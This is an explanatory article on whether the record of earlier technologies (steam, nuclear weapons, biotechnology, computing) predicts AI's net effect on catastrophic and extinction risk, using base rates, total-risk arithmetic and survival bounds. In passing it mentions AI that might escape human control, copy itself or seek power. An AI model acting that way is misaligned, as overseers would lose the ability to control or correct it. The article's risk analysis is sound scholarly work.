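# What earlier technologies can tell us about AI's net effect on catastrophic risk

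## What does it mean to predict AI's net effect on catastrophic risk from earlier technologies?

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable lasting damage. Advanced AI could raise or lower that chance. It might help people stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, but it might also help somebody build a weapon, or it might escape human control. No one has yet seen the full effects of such a technology, so people often try to predict them from earlier technologies, such as steam power, electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet. Optimists and pessimists draw opposite conclusions from largely the same history.

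### Terms

Scholars have not agreed on how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe in this sense. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, mentions one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people. The examples listed in a 2022 bill in the U.S. Congress include severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

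Extinction means the death of every human being, a much higher threshold than catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war between Russia and the United States is unlikely to cause extinction directly, even though he cites a model in which over 5 billion people could die afterward. Other modelers expect less soot and a milder outcome. A ten-kilometer asteroid, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, is a better example of an extinction threat, though some scholars think some people would survive even that. Many writers use a related term, existential risk. The U.S. Congress uses it only for extinction, while philosophers usually also include any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

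A technology's net effect is the change it makes in total catastrophic risk, counting both the risks it adds and the risks it removes. For example, a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to speed up vaccines makes natural outbreaks less deadly but also creates the possibility of a leak. Its net effect is the risk added by a possible leak minus the reduction in risk from natural outbreaks. Much writing on AI covers only the added risks or only the removed ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), for instance, deals mainly with how present-day AI could increase existential risk and explicitly does not assess the net effect.

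A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes other inventions possible. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples. The last property matters most for risk because, as the technology improves, research in the industries that use it also becomes more productive, and some of that research may concern weapons or vaccines.

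A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. An insurer pricing a 19-year-old's car insurance looks at other drivers of that age (the reference class) and the share of them who crashed last year (the base rate). *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) defends starting from a base rate by citing research that finds the best forecasters typically do this and then adjust.

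Forecasters can do roughly the same for catastrophes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, he estimates 0.2% a year. The choice of threshold can therefore change the forecast by a factor of ten, even before any adjustment for AI.

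### Three claims that people run together

People who defend technology's record often mean that it has made the average life better. For example, *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, an essay from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says that electricity, motor transport, telecommunications and computing each improved people's lives profoundly, and that the benefits far outweighed the harm from pollution and accidents. The essay gives no figures for this, but few people would dispute it.

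Another claim is that technology has lowered deaths from common dangers such as hunger. Steinhardt's data give this some support. Among events that killed at least one person in a thousand worldwide, he found nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. He considers better food production and storage a plausible reason for the decline.

The claim that matters for catastrophic risk, that technology has lowered the chance of the worst events, does not follow from the other two. Suppose an invention adds ten years to everyone's life but also carries a 1% chance per century of killing everybody. People live longer and fewer die of disease, but the chance of extinction has gone up. Conversely, a program to deflect asteroids costs taxpayers money and would save nobody in almost every century, yet it lowers the chance of the worst outcome.

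The claims also call for different evidence. Demographers can count births, deaths and famines, but even an accurate chart of rising life expectancy cannot settle a dispute about catastrophic risk. Human extinction has never happened, and an event that kills a tenth of humanity is so rare that we can't estimate its frequency well from a few centuries of data. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some catastrophic events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some arise from several trends acting on one another.

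An answer about total risk also doesn't settle whether a technology is worth having. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that a measure of total risk counts the dangers AI brings but not how much closer it brings humanity to realizing its potential. Someone could therefore accept that AI raises total risk and still favor it.

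### The arithmetic of total risk

Humanity gets through a century only if it gets through every hazard in that century. If the hazards are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through them all is the product of the separate chances. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the probability of each catastrophe. Total risk is then

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

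*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports experiments based on this product. Participants divided a budget among three hazards to maximize humanity's chance of surviving all of them. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the hazards humanity was least likely to survive. The product can be counterintuitive, which may partly explain this. If the chances of surviving two hazards are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is more than 4% of 80%. When all the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks.

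Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Hazard (invented figures) | Risk per century without AI | Risk per century with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 3% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 2% |
| Natural disaster | 1% | 0.67% |
| AI itself | none | 3% |
| **Total** | **6.85%** | **7.46%** |

In this invented world, AI cuts every older risk by a third, but total risk still rises because AI adds a risk of its own. A historian could truthfully report that pandemics, wars and natural disasters had all become less dangerous, but would be wrong to conclude that AI had lowered total risk. With the older risks cut by a third, AI lowers the total only if its own risk stays below about 2.36%.

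The size of the existing risks also limits how much good AI can do. In the example, those risks total 6.85%, so no amount of protection could make up for an AI risk above that. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI, which under the formula leaves about 7.4% for everything else. If AI removed all of that 7.4% but added its own 10%, the century would be more dangerous with AI than without it. These estimates are one philosopher's judgments, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them.

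The length of the period considered can reverse the result. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them (asteroids, nuclear war), and step risks, which come all at once with a single transition. It treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step that either ends in catastrophe or leaves behind a system able to remove the remaining dangers. With the same figures, the other hazards, at 7.4% per century, add up to about 14% over two centuries, which is more than a one-time risk of 10%. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about the net effect because one is thinking of this century and the other of the next thousand years. The long view also relies on the strong assumption that AI would remove the other risks if it went well.

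Real hazards sometimes coincide because they share a cause, so they are not independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that shared models or infrastructure can produce simultaneous failures without one failure causing another. This kind of dependence can change how much the hazards overlap without changing the risk of each one. In the invented example, the total risk without AI could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if the hazards overlap as much as possible, to 7%, if no two ever strike in the same century. With AI, it could be anywhere from 3% to 7.67%. These ranges are nearly the same, so the separate figures alone do not show whether AI made this world safer.

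One hazard can also raise the risk from another, which changes the separate figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a planet that lacks the resources to divert an asteroid because it is still recovering from a nuclear war. AI could affect other hazards in a similar way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), expect that AI could make bioweapons deadlier and reduce the expertise needed to obtain them, and that cyberattacks carried out with AI could make war more likely. In the table, the effect on bioweapons would mean a pandemic risk above 3%, instead of the 2% assumed in the example. The formula still works for dependent hazards if each r is the chance of a hazard given that the earlier ones on the list did not happen, but nobody has good estimates of those chances.

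The list of hazards is never complete, either. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, who use the same product in *Universal Doomsday* (2013) to estimate how many civilizations last, remark that no one before the 1930s could have imagined the threat of nuclear war. A general-purpose technology makes other inventions possible, and some of the hazards it leads to may still be unknown.

### What each side infers from history

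In its strongest form, the optimist's argument is that people have introduced many powerful technologies over several centuries, often despite predictions of ruin, and none has itself caused a global catastrophe. Societies found ways to manage the risks and used the new technologies to fight older dangers such as famine. On this view, AI is another such technology, so the best first guess is that it will not increase the world's exposure to catastrophe and will probably reduce it.

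*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, also points to past predictions of doom that failed, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving to the end of the century. Steinhardt, who worries about AI, accepts part of the optimist's case. He reasons that since none of the many past technologies caused a catastrophe by his definition, a new one cannot by itself raise the risk far above the base rate. This argument depends heavily on what counts as causing a catastrophe, because his list of catastrophes includes wars, which armies fought with the technology of their day.

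Pessimists argue that there was little natural risk for technology to remove. Ord puts all natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so perfect protection against every asteroid and supervolcano would lower total risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. His estimate for engineered pandemics alone is 1 in 30. If those numbers are roughly right, technology has already added far more extinction risk than it could ever have removed. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that some of the most destructive technologies are recent and that more are likely to follow. Because AI would speed up their arrival, pessimists conclude that the best first guess is that it raises total risk.

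Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of threshold for catastrophe. For extinction, the pessimist's conclusion is hard to avoid unless Ord's estimates of man-made risks are far too high, and critics think he overestimates the risk from engineered pandemics. The optimist has a much stronger case for events that kill a few percent of humanity, because plague and famine did that repeatedly and so technology had a large risk to reduce.

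Both inferences need premises that a list of past events does not supply. The optimist has to assume that the chance of disaster was low all along in the past cases. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared one atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. It did not, but that outcome alone does not show that the risk was low. The pessimist has to assume that at least some technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, carried a serious chance of catastrophe throughout the years in which none happened.

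Optimists also need the long run of years without a technological catastrophe to be strong evidence that the risk was low. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate extinction risk from past inventions and found that the answer depends heavily on the probability one starts with, since no one has ever observed a human extinction. Pessimists have to treat survival as weak evidence, which is hard to do while arguing from the growing power of technology, because that argument relies on history too.

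Predicting AI's effect from earlier technologies also requires that AI resemble the cases on the list. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats it as similar to other general-purpose technologies, whose effects arrive only as people build applications and industries adopt them. The ITIF essay concedes that the good record of the last two hundred years would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike any technology before it. Steinhardt thinks AI shares traits with the things that did cause catastrophes, since it can copy itself and may seek power. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of human extinction through AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) finds no closely matching class, only loose analogies on both sides. A pessimist who fully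 accepts that view gives up the appeal to history and has to argue from what AI systems are and what they can do.

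## What does the record of earlier technologies show?

Most technologies that transformed the economy added some dangers and reduced others. The table lists one added danger and one reduced danger for each of seven technologies. Its last column shows the number of years from an early milestone to a clear sign of the added danger, such as a scientific warning or a first use. In most cases no catastrophe has followed.

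| Technology | A danger it added | A danger it reduced | Time before the danger became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Epidemics from livestock and crowded settlements | Extinction of a small human population | Thousands of years |
| Steam and fossil energy | Climate change | Famine, because trains and ships could move grain | Over 200 years |
| Industrial chemistry | Loss of the ozone layer | Famine, through synthetic fertilizer | About 45 years (1928 to 1974) |
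| Electricity | Very large blackouts, for example after a solar storm | Epidemics, through pumped clean water and refrigerated vaccines | About a century (1882 to 1989) |
| Nuclear physics | Nuclear war | Possibly war between great powers, through deterrence | Under 7 years (1938 to 1945) |
| Biotechnology | Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics, through faster vaccines | About 40 years (1973 to 2011) |
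| Computing | Cyberattacks on power and water systems | Asteroid impacts, through automated sky surveys | About 65 years (1945 to 2010) |

Farming put people in close contact with animals and with each other. Urban's *History Lessons for the AI Revolution* dates the change to roughly 12,000 to 8000 BCE and says pandemic diseases probably came from living beside livestock. But farming also fed a much larger population, which is harder to wipe out.

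The first commercially successful steam engine appeared in 1712, more than two centuries before scientists could show that burning coal and oil was warming the planet. In the meantime, railways and steamships let merchants and governments send grain to places where the harvest had failed.

Chemists developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and manufacturers liked them because they weren't flammable or toxic. Two other chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry also made synthetic fertilizer, which probably contributed to the fall in large famines that Steinhardt found.

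Electricity made cities depend on power grids. In 1989, about a century after the first public power stations opened, a solar storm blacked out Quebec for around nine hours. A much stronger storm could do more damage over a wider area.

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The danger came quickly because governments were trying to build a weapon. Nuclear weapons may also have discouraged wars between great powers, though Steinhardt attributes the decline in wars to American dominance.

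Biologists first moved genes between organisms in the laboratory in 1973. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists also used biotechnology to develop COVID-19 vaccines in under a year.

ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was running by 1945. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Astronomers now use computers to search for asteroids and predict their orbits.

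Of the seven added dangers, only epidemics have killed more than 1% of humanity so far. Steinhardt's claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe is therefore true only if farming does not count as a technology, or if its link to disease is too indirect to count as a cause.

The most extreme risks come from very few of these technologies. A blackout or a cyberattack could kill many people, but it would probably have to set off a war or a famine to kill a tenth of humanity. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could do that far more directly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly distinguishes writing, printing, industry and the internet, which were disruptive but became governable, from nuclear weapons, which brought risks to civilization. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics make up more than a third of this century's existential risk from sources other than AI.

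The benefits are spread much more widely, but they overlap. Railways and fertilizer both made famine less likely, and a famine that railways would have prevented anyway should not be counted again as a benefit of fertilizer. So adding up each technology's benefits separately would exaggerate the total.

Counting how many technologies turned out well can also mislead. Suppose six technologies each lower total risk by half a percentage point and a seventh raises it by four. Six of the seven make the world safer, but all seven together raise total risk by one percentage point. Anyone who uses this record to support optimism or pessimism about AI has to argue that AI will resemble the six or the seventh, respectively.

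### How often catastrophes have happened

Determining whether the world became more dangerous while these technologies spread requires a count of catastrophes. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divides each death toll by the world population at the time. It identifies 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labor and 3 natural disasters. It also considers technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

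Seventeen events passed his stricter test of killing at least 1% of humanity within a decade, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Since 1500, 51 events have passed the looser test, or about one a decade. These include the 11 on which he based his 2% annual rate.

Steinhardt used a curve to estimate how often still larger events occur. He found that above the 1% threshold, frequency falls roughly in proportion to size, so an event that kills 10% of humanity is about a tenth as likely as one that kills 1%. His figure of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years, comes from this curve. At that rate we would expect only about one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the curve than on a count of past events.

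The shape of the curve matters even more for extinction. Steinhardt does not extend his curve that far, but doing so would give about a 2% chance of extinction per century. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses a similar method, fitting 111 types of distribution to war deaths since 1816, but finds astronomically low odds of a war causing extinction in any given year. The two use different data, but both extrapolate far beyond it. Steinhardt's curve is also wrong for smaller events. It predicts that an event killing 0.1% of humanity will happen every five years, but he observed one about every twelve.

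It's also unclear whether the rate has changed. Two statistical tests found no sign of a change between 1500 and 1900. Recorded catastrophes were much more common between 1850 and 1950, but Steinhardt suspects this is because records improved, since even famines seem to become more common in the 1900s, when better technology should have made them rarer.

The first half of the twentieth century had 16 large famines, wars and epidemics, and the second half had three. The average since 1500 is about five such events every fifty years. If they arrive at random at that rate, about one half-century in four would have three or fewer. A count of three would be more unusual if historians missed many older events, because the true average would then be higher. Still, these numbers alone are weak evidence that the period's technology made such events rarer.

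Steinhardt considers whether to measure the frequency of catastrophes against economic growth instead of years. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes kept pace with growth, each recent decade should have had many more than a decade in the distant past. He doesn't see that increase in the data, which counts against the simplest version of the pessimist's argument, that more technological power always means more catastrophes.

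The count is weaker evidence about what technology causes. Steinhardt concludes that technology was not a direct culprit in most human catastrophes, but this leaves open whether it was an indirect one. He notes that disease killed most of those who died in the European colonization of the Americas. Oceangoing ships carried the germs there, so technology counts as a cause if we ask what would have happened without the ships, but not if we count only what killed people directly.

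For AI, Steinhardt starts from the 5% chance, based on history, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He then adds 10 percentage points based on his judgment of AI's properties, so someone could accept his historical analysis and still reject the larger part of his forecast. In making that judgment, he takes into account that other technologies have not caused catastrophes and that AI might help with famine and climate change, but he gives more weight to features that few other technologies share.

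### Harm to the people living through a transition

Optimists can still argue that technology has made people richer and healthier in the long run, however many died along the way. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (Manheim, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this but argues that it leaves out the people who lived through the change. Its title is a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*.

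The essay relies mainly on two cases. Agriculture produced more food but led to about 10,000 years of worse health and shorter lives, because farmers ate poorly and larger populations fought larger wars. Industrialization brought jobs and cheap goods but also did harm, for closer to 100 years. Death rates in Britain rose in the mid-1800s, especially among children in the growing towns. Better sanitation offset some of this after John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to its source in 1854 and London built its sewers.

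Manheim sees public health as the main exception. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control helped people almost at once and kept helping them. He attributes the difference to what a technology does first. A vaccine directly prevents a disease, whereas a technology that changes production or coordination first gives some groups more power, which they may use at other people's expense. If he is right, AI that designs vaccines and AI that reorganizes the economy belong in different reference classes, even if the same model does both.

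He also warns against judging AI by its early benefits. Agriculture first provided more food, and the harm came later, as societies reorganized around it. Useful AI products are therefore weak evidence of what the transition will be like.

Extrapolating from these cases is much shakier. Manheim suggests that AI's harmful phase might be shorter than industry's by the same factor that industry's was shorter than agriculture's. Dividing industry's 100 years by that factor of 100 gives a single terrible year, but two rough figures cannot establish a trend. He looked for more cases by asking ChatGPT to list the five largest technological transformations and then asking whether each might have been harmful at first. He admits that the second question was leading, and the answers illustrate his argument but do not test it. He also acknowledges that the sample is tiny and that AI may belong in a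 different reference class.

One commenter questioned whether industrialization had made war deadlier, since the Thirty Years' War killed a very large share of the people in its path, mostly through hunger. Another cited the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. Manheim replied that the rebellion involved mass-produced weapons, and that industrial war looks no worse overall only because there has been no third world war. Manheim thus concedes that the record so far does not show industrial war to be worse overall, and the argument that it is worse depends largely on how likely a third world war was.

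Another commenter objected that cities were deadly long before factories. Since Roman times, large cities had been "population sinks", where more people died than were born, and child labor was already normal. The commenter also doubted that London needed industrial technology to build better sewers, since Rome had aqueducts many centuries earlier. Manheim answered that plenty of data shows great harm in the areas that industrialized first. Both may be right, because industry could do harm by drawing more people into cities that were already unhealthy. But then Manheim can't blame industry for all the deaths in industrial towns, only for the deaths beyond the number the same people would have suffered in the countryside.

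Some readers preferred a different measure. One pointed out that farming eventually supported far more people, many of them with lives worth living. Manheim disagreed, more over values than over history, and thought this would be little comfort to those whose own lives got worse.

Even if all the objections fail, the essay supports only a limited conclusion about catastrophic risk. It undermines the claim that new technology has usually been good for the people who first live with it, but ten thousand years of poor nutrition, though terribly harmful, did not threaten humanity's survival. To show that catastrophe is most likely during a transition, one would need evidence that catastrophes cluster in such periods. The cluster between 1850 and 1950 might count, but Steinhardt suspects it comes from better records.

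### Past warnings and past reassurances

People who think fears about AI are overblown often point to earlier fears that now look silly. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* gives several examples. A sixteenth-century vicar told his congregation to root out printing before it rooted them out. An Ohio school board called the steam railroad a device of Satan, and other critics thought passing trains would stop cows from grazing and hens from laying. When clergy in Baltimore preached against the telegraph, Samuel Morse's assistant feared that rioters would destroy the equipment.

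CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* gives more recent examples. In 1964 the *New Republic* wrote that the world had entered an age of famine, and in the early 1970s others said the planet could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has about 8 billion. CSIS calls the alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

These predictions failed in different ways, and some were partly right. The one about hens was false. The vicar feared for his church, and religious division and war did follow the spread of printing, as Manheim mentions in a footnote. The famine warning was wrong but not foolish, since a famine in China had killed tens of millions of people only a few years earlier. Harvests then rose, partly because plant breeders and governments worked hard to raise them. When people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can later look like a false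 alarm.

More importantly, the vicar and the school board did not predict that a machine would kill everyone. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looked for fears of a technological apocalypse around the start of the Industrial Revolution and found none. The closest earlier match it found was Christian movements that expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia. *On AI Doom*, a newsletter essay, dates scientifically serious fears of human extinction to the invention of nuclear weapons. By that dating, such warnings go back only about eighty years, which is far too short a time to conclude from their failure so far that they will always be wrong.

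Survival also doesn't prove all of those warnings wrong. Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity lasting the century, which still left a one-in-four chance that it would. His forecast was probably too gloomy, but we can't tell by how much from one good outcome.

Experts have been too calm as well. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, but he expected the change to be slow and thought it might improve the climate. In 1926 a committee appointed by the U.S. Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, despite warnings from public health researchers. Drivers in at least one country could still buy it until 2021.

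Rutherford's mistake is especially useful here because he knew more about atoms than almost anyone alive, whereas the vicar had no real account of how the harm would happen. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 could not produce useful power, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find better ones. Even with his excellent understanding of the science, he did not foresee what others would discover.

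Predictions about AI itself have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016) placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, though it found that later writers often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimistic predictions had failed. Their caution was reasonable at the time, but a failed forecast about timing doesn't show that the technology will never arrive.

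The Brookings article that collects the old alarms also contains an example of excessive calm. Written before ChatGPT, it says that research on human-like AI was not moving at the feared pace and quotes a computer scientist who said the field had largely stopped trying to imitate human thinking. That reassurance has not held up. The article also calls Victorian unease about Charles Babbage's mechanical computer overwrought, but as it points out, he never fully built the machine, so the example can't show whether the unease was justified.

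Writers have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the same history. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people have repeatedly reacted to new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the new laws protect established companies and discourage experiments. Brookings finds the old alarms laughable but concludes that regulation was crucial in limiting the harm new technologies did. If Brookings is right, some of the technologies that Dickinson would have left alone turned out well because governments regulated them.

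Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. The record of predictions fits that view. People who start with the vicar will conclude that people panic, while those who start with Rutherford will conclude that experts miss things. To estimate how often warnings and reassurances are right, a researcher would have to collect past examples of both without knowing how they turned out, including the many forgotten ones, and then check the outcomes.

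## How much does humanity's survival so far tell us?

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, which is some evidence that those technologies were not extremely dangerous. The strength of the evidence depends on how many chances there were for disaster. Someone who survives a hundred rounds of Russian roulette can be almost sure that the gun isn't loaded, but would have learned little from surviving only one. Researchers have counted humanity's chances for disaster in inventions and in years. Survival is direct evidence only about the risk of extinction, since humanity has also survived many wars, plagues and famines that killed millions.

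### Counting inventions

Suppose people have made n inventions that might have wiped out humanity, and none of them did. That record doesn't prove that the next such invention is perfectly safe, but the simplest estimate of its risk, zero out of n, implies that it is. Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a prior, which describes what someone believes about the risk before looking at the record, and then updating it based on the record.

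Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5). It allows for every possible chance of extinction per invention, from 0% to 100%, and gives extra weight to values near the two ends. In the arithmetic, it works as if someone had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n real survivals, the tally is half an extinction in n + 1 inventions, so the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention is

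0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

This gives 50% before any inventions, 25% after one safe invention and about 4.5% after ten.

To find n, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. Grouping them into fairly distinct categories gave an estimate of 4.5%, which corresponds to ten categories, while counting each invention separately gave about 0.5%, which corresponds to about 91 inventions. He also used the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening. That gave 5.9%, which corresponds to seven or eight past threats.

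These figures are for extinction within ten years of an invention. His figures for fifty years are hardly any higher, at 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%. The formula has no term for time, so the small increase presumably comes from leaving out inventions less than fifty years old, which makes n smaller.

The 4.5% and 0.5% estimates differ mostly because the first is per category of invention and the second is per invention. Ten categories at 4.5% each add up to 0.45 expected extinctions, and 91 inventions at 0.54% each add up to 0.49. The formula spreads roughly half an expected extinction across the record, however finely someone divides it. Which estimate suits AI depends on whether AI counts as one more invention or as a whole new category. If AI led to nine separate threatening inventions, each with a risk of about 0.5%, the combined risk would be nearly 5%, close to the category estimate. Since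 a general-purpose technology makes many other inventions possible, the category estimate seems fairer for AI.

The choice of prior matters at least as much. In a Beta(a, b) prior, a is the number of imaginary extinctions and b is the number of imaginary survivals, and the estimate after n real survivals is a / (a + b + n). Four priors give the following estimates for Freitas-Groff's two main counts.

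| Prior | Before any inventions | After 10 survivals | After 91 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.54% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.91% | 0.11% |
| Beta(0.5, 499.5) | 0.1% | 0.098% | 0.085% |

The last row describes somebody who first thinks a threatening invention has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already watched 500 inventions. Ten survivals hardly change this person's estimate. Somebody who starts at 50% with a weak prior lowers their estimate a great deal but still ends up with a much higher one, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

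Freitas-Groff expects his extinction estimates to be too high because they start from 50% and ignore other information, such as the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. He also acknowledges that his list of threatening inventions is subjective, and in his overall averages he gives this method much less weight than comparisons with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

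He also calculates, without needing a prior, how dangerous each technology would have to be for humanity to have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. The risk would have to be about 37% per category, or 4.9% per invention. So if ten categories are the right count, the record is strong evidence only against a view hardly anyone holds, that a typical threatening technology had more than a one in three chance of ending humanity.

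Another problem with counting inventions, however carefully, is that it treats an invention as safe once ten or fifty years have passed without extinction. Nuclear weapons pass that test, but nine countries still have them, and each year carries some risk of nuclear war.

### Counting years

For a danger that continues from year to year, a better measure is how long people have lived with it. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used this approach for natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases. The approach doesn't require a complete list of dangers, because humanity has survived all of them, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

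If natural extinction has the same probability μ every year, the chance of lasting t years is about e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be only about 1 in 22,000, so the true rate is probably lower.

To turn this into a bound, they compare each rate with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million a year. By their strict standard, they reject a rate if it makes humanity's survival less than a millionth as likely as the negligible rate does. This leaves only rates below about 1 in 14,000 a year, and the authors describe that bound as almost guaranteed. By their looser standard, they reject a rate if it makes survival less than a tenth as likely. The bound is then 1 in 87,000 a year, which they call likely. Both figures come from short formulas:

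strict bound = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069 a year

looser bound = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000012 a year

A longer record gives a tighter bound. Fossils from Morocco suggest that our species may be about 315,000 years old, which would lower the looser bound to 1 in 137,000 a year. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about 2 million years old. If its whole history counts, the bound is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century, close to Ord's estimate for all natural existential risk.

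Other evidence fits these bounds. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Geologists have identified 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, close to the strict bound, but most of them probably couldn't kill everyone. The largest of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

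Survival is strong evidence about natural extinction risk, even though only survivors are around to examine the record. But the bounds it gives apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly exclude nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change, because our ancestors did not face them.

Some dangers are partly natural and partly modern, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. The bounds still help a little with these. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone has to explain how modern life made the risk at least 14 times higher than nature alone could have made it, or at least 870 times higher under the tightest bound.

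For entirely modern dangers, the authors rely on rougher judgments. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Kennedy's odds imply an extinction risk that year of more than four times the strict natural bound. That fraction is an assumption, and the authors admit that their argument that man-made risks are greater is much more speculative than their argument about natural risks.

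The same method works for the nuclear age, but the record is far shorter, at 81 years since 1945. It excludes annual extinction risks above about 16% by the strict standard and above about 2.8% by the looser one.

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 81 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2.8% | 10% | 94% |
| 15.7% | 1 in a million | Over 99.99% |

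If the risk of human extinction were 1% a year, humanity would more likely than not die out within a century. But it would still have had a 44% chance of surviving from 1945 to today, so its survival so far would not be surprising.

Humanity's survival so far is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. Russell's three-to-one odds against survival imply a risk of about 3.7% a year. If the risk had been that high since 1945, the chance of surviving until now would have been only about 5%. But survival is very weak evidence against Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk for the coming century. That estimate implies a risk of about 0.18% a year, and at that rate humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving the past 81 years.

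These percentages are chances of surviving at a given level of risk. To find the chance that the risk was at that level, we again need a prior. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the annual risk since 1945 was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of survival was 44% in the first case and 99% in the second. Survival should therefore lower this person's probability for the 1% case from 50% to about 31%, which is a real change but far too small to settle which level is correct.

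The same arithmetic works for smaller catastrophes, as long as none has happened in the period. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity since 1945, so the record rules out the same annual rates for such a war as for extinction. Steinhardt's 0.2% annual rate for catastrophes of that size from any cause is far too low for 81 years without one to contradict.

### Bostrom's urn

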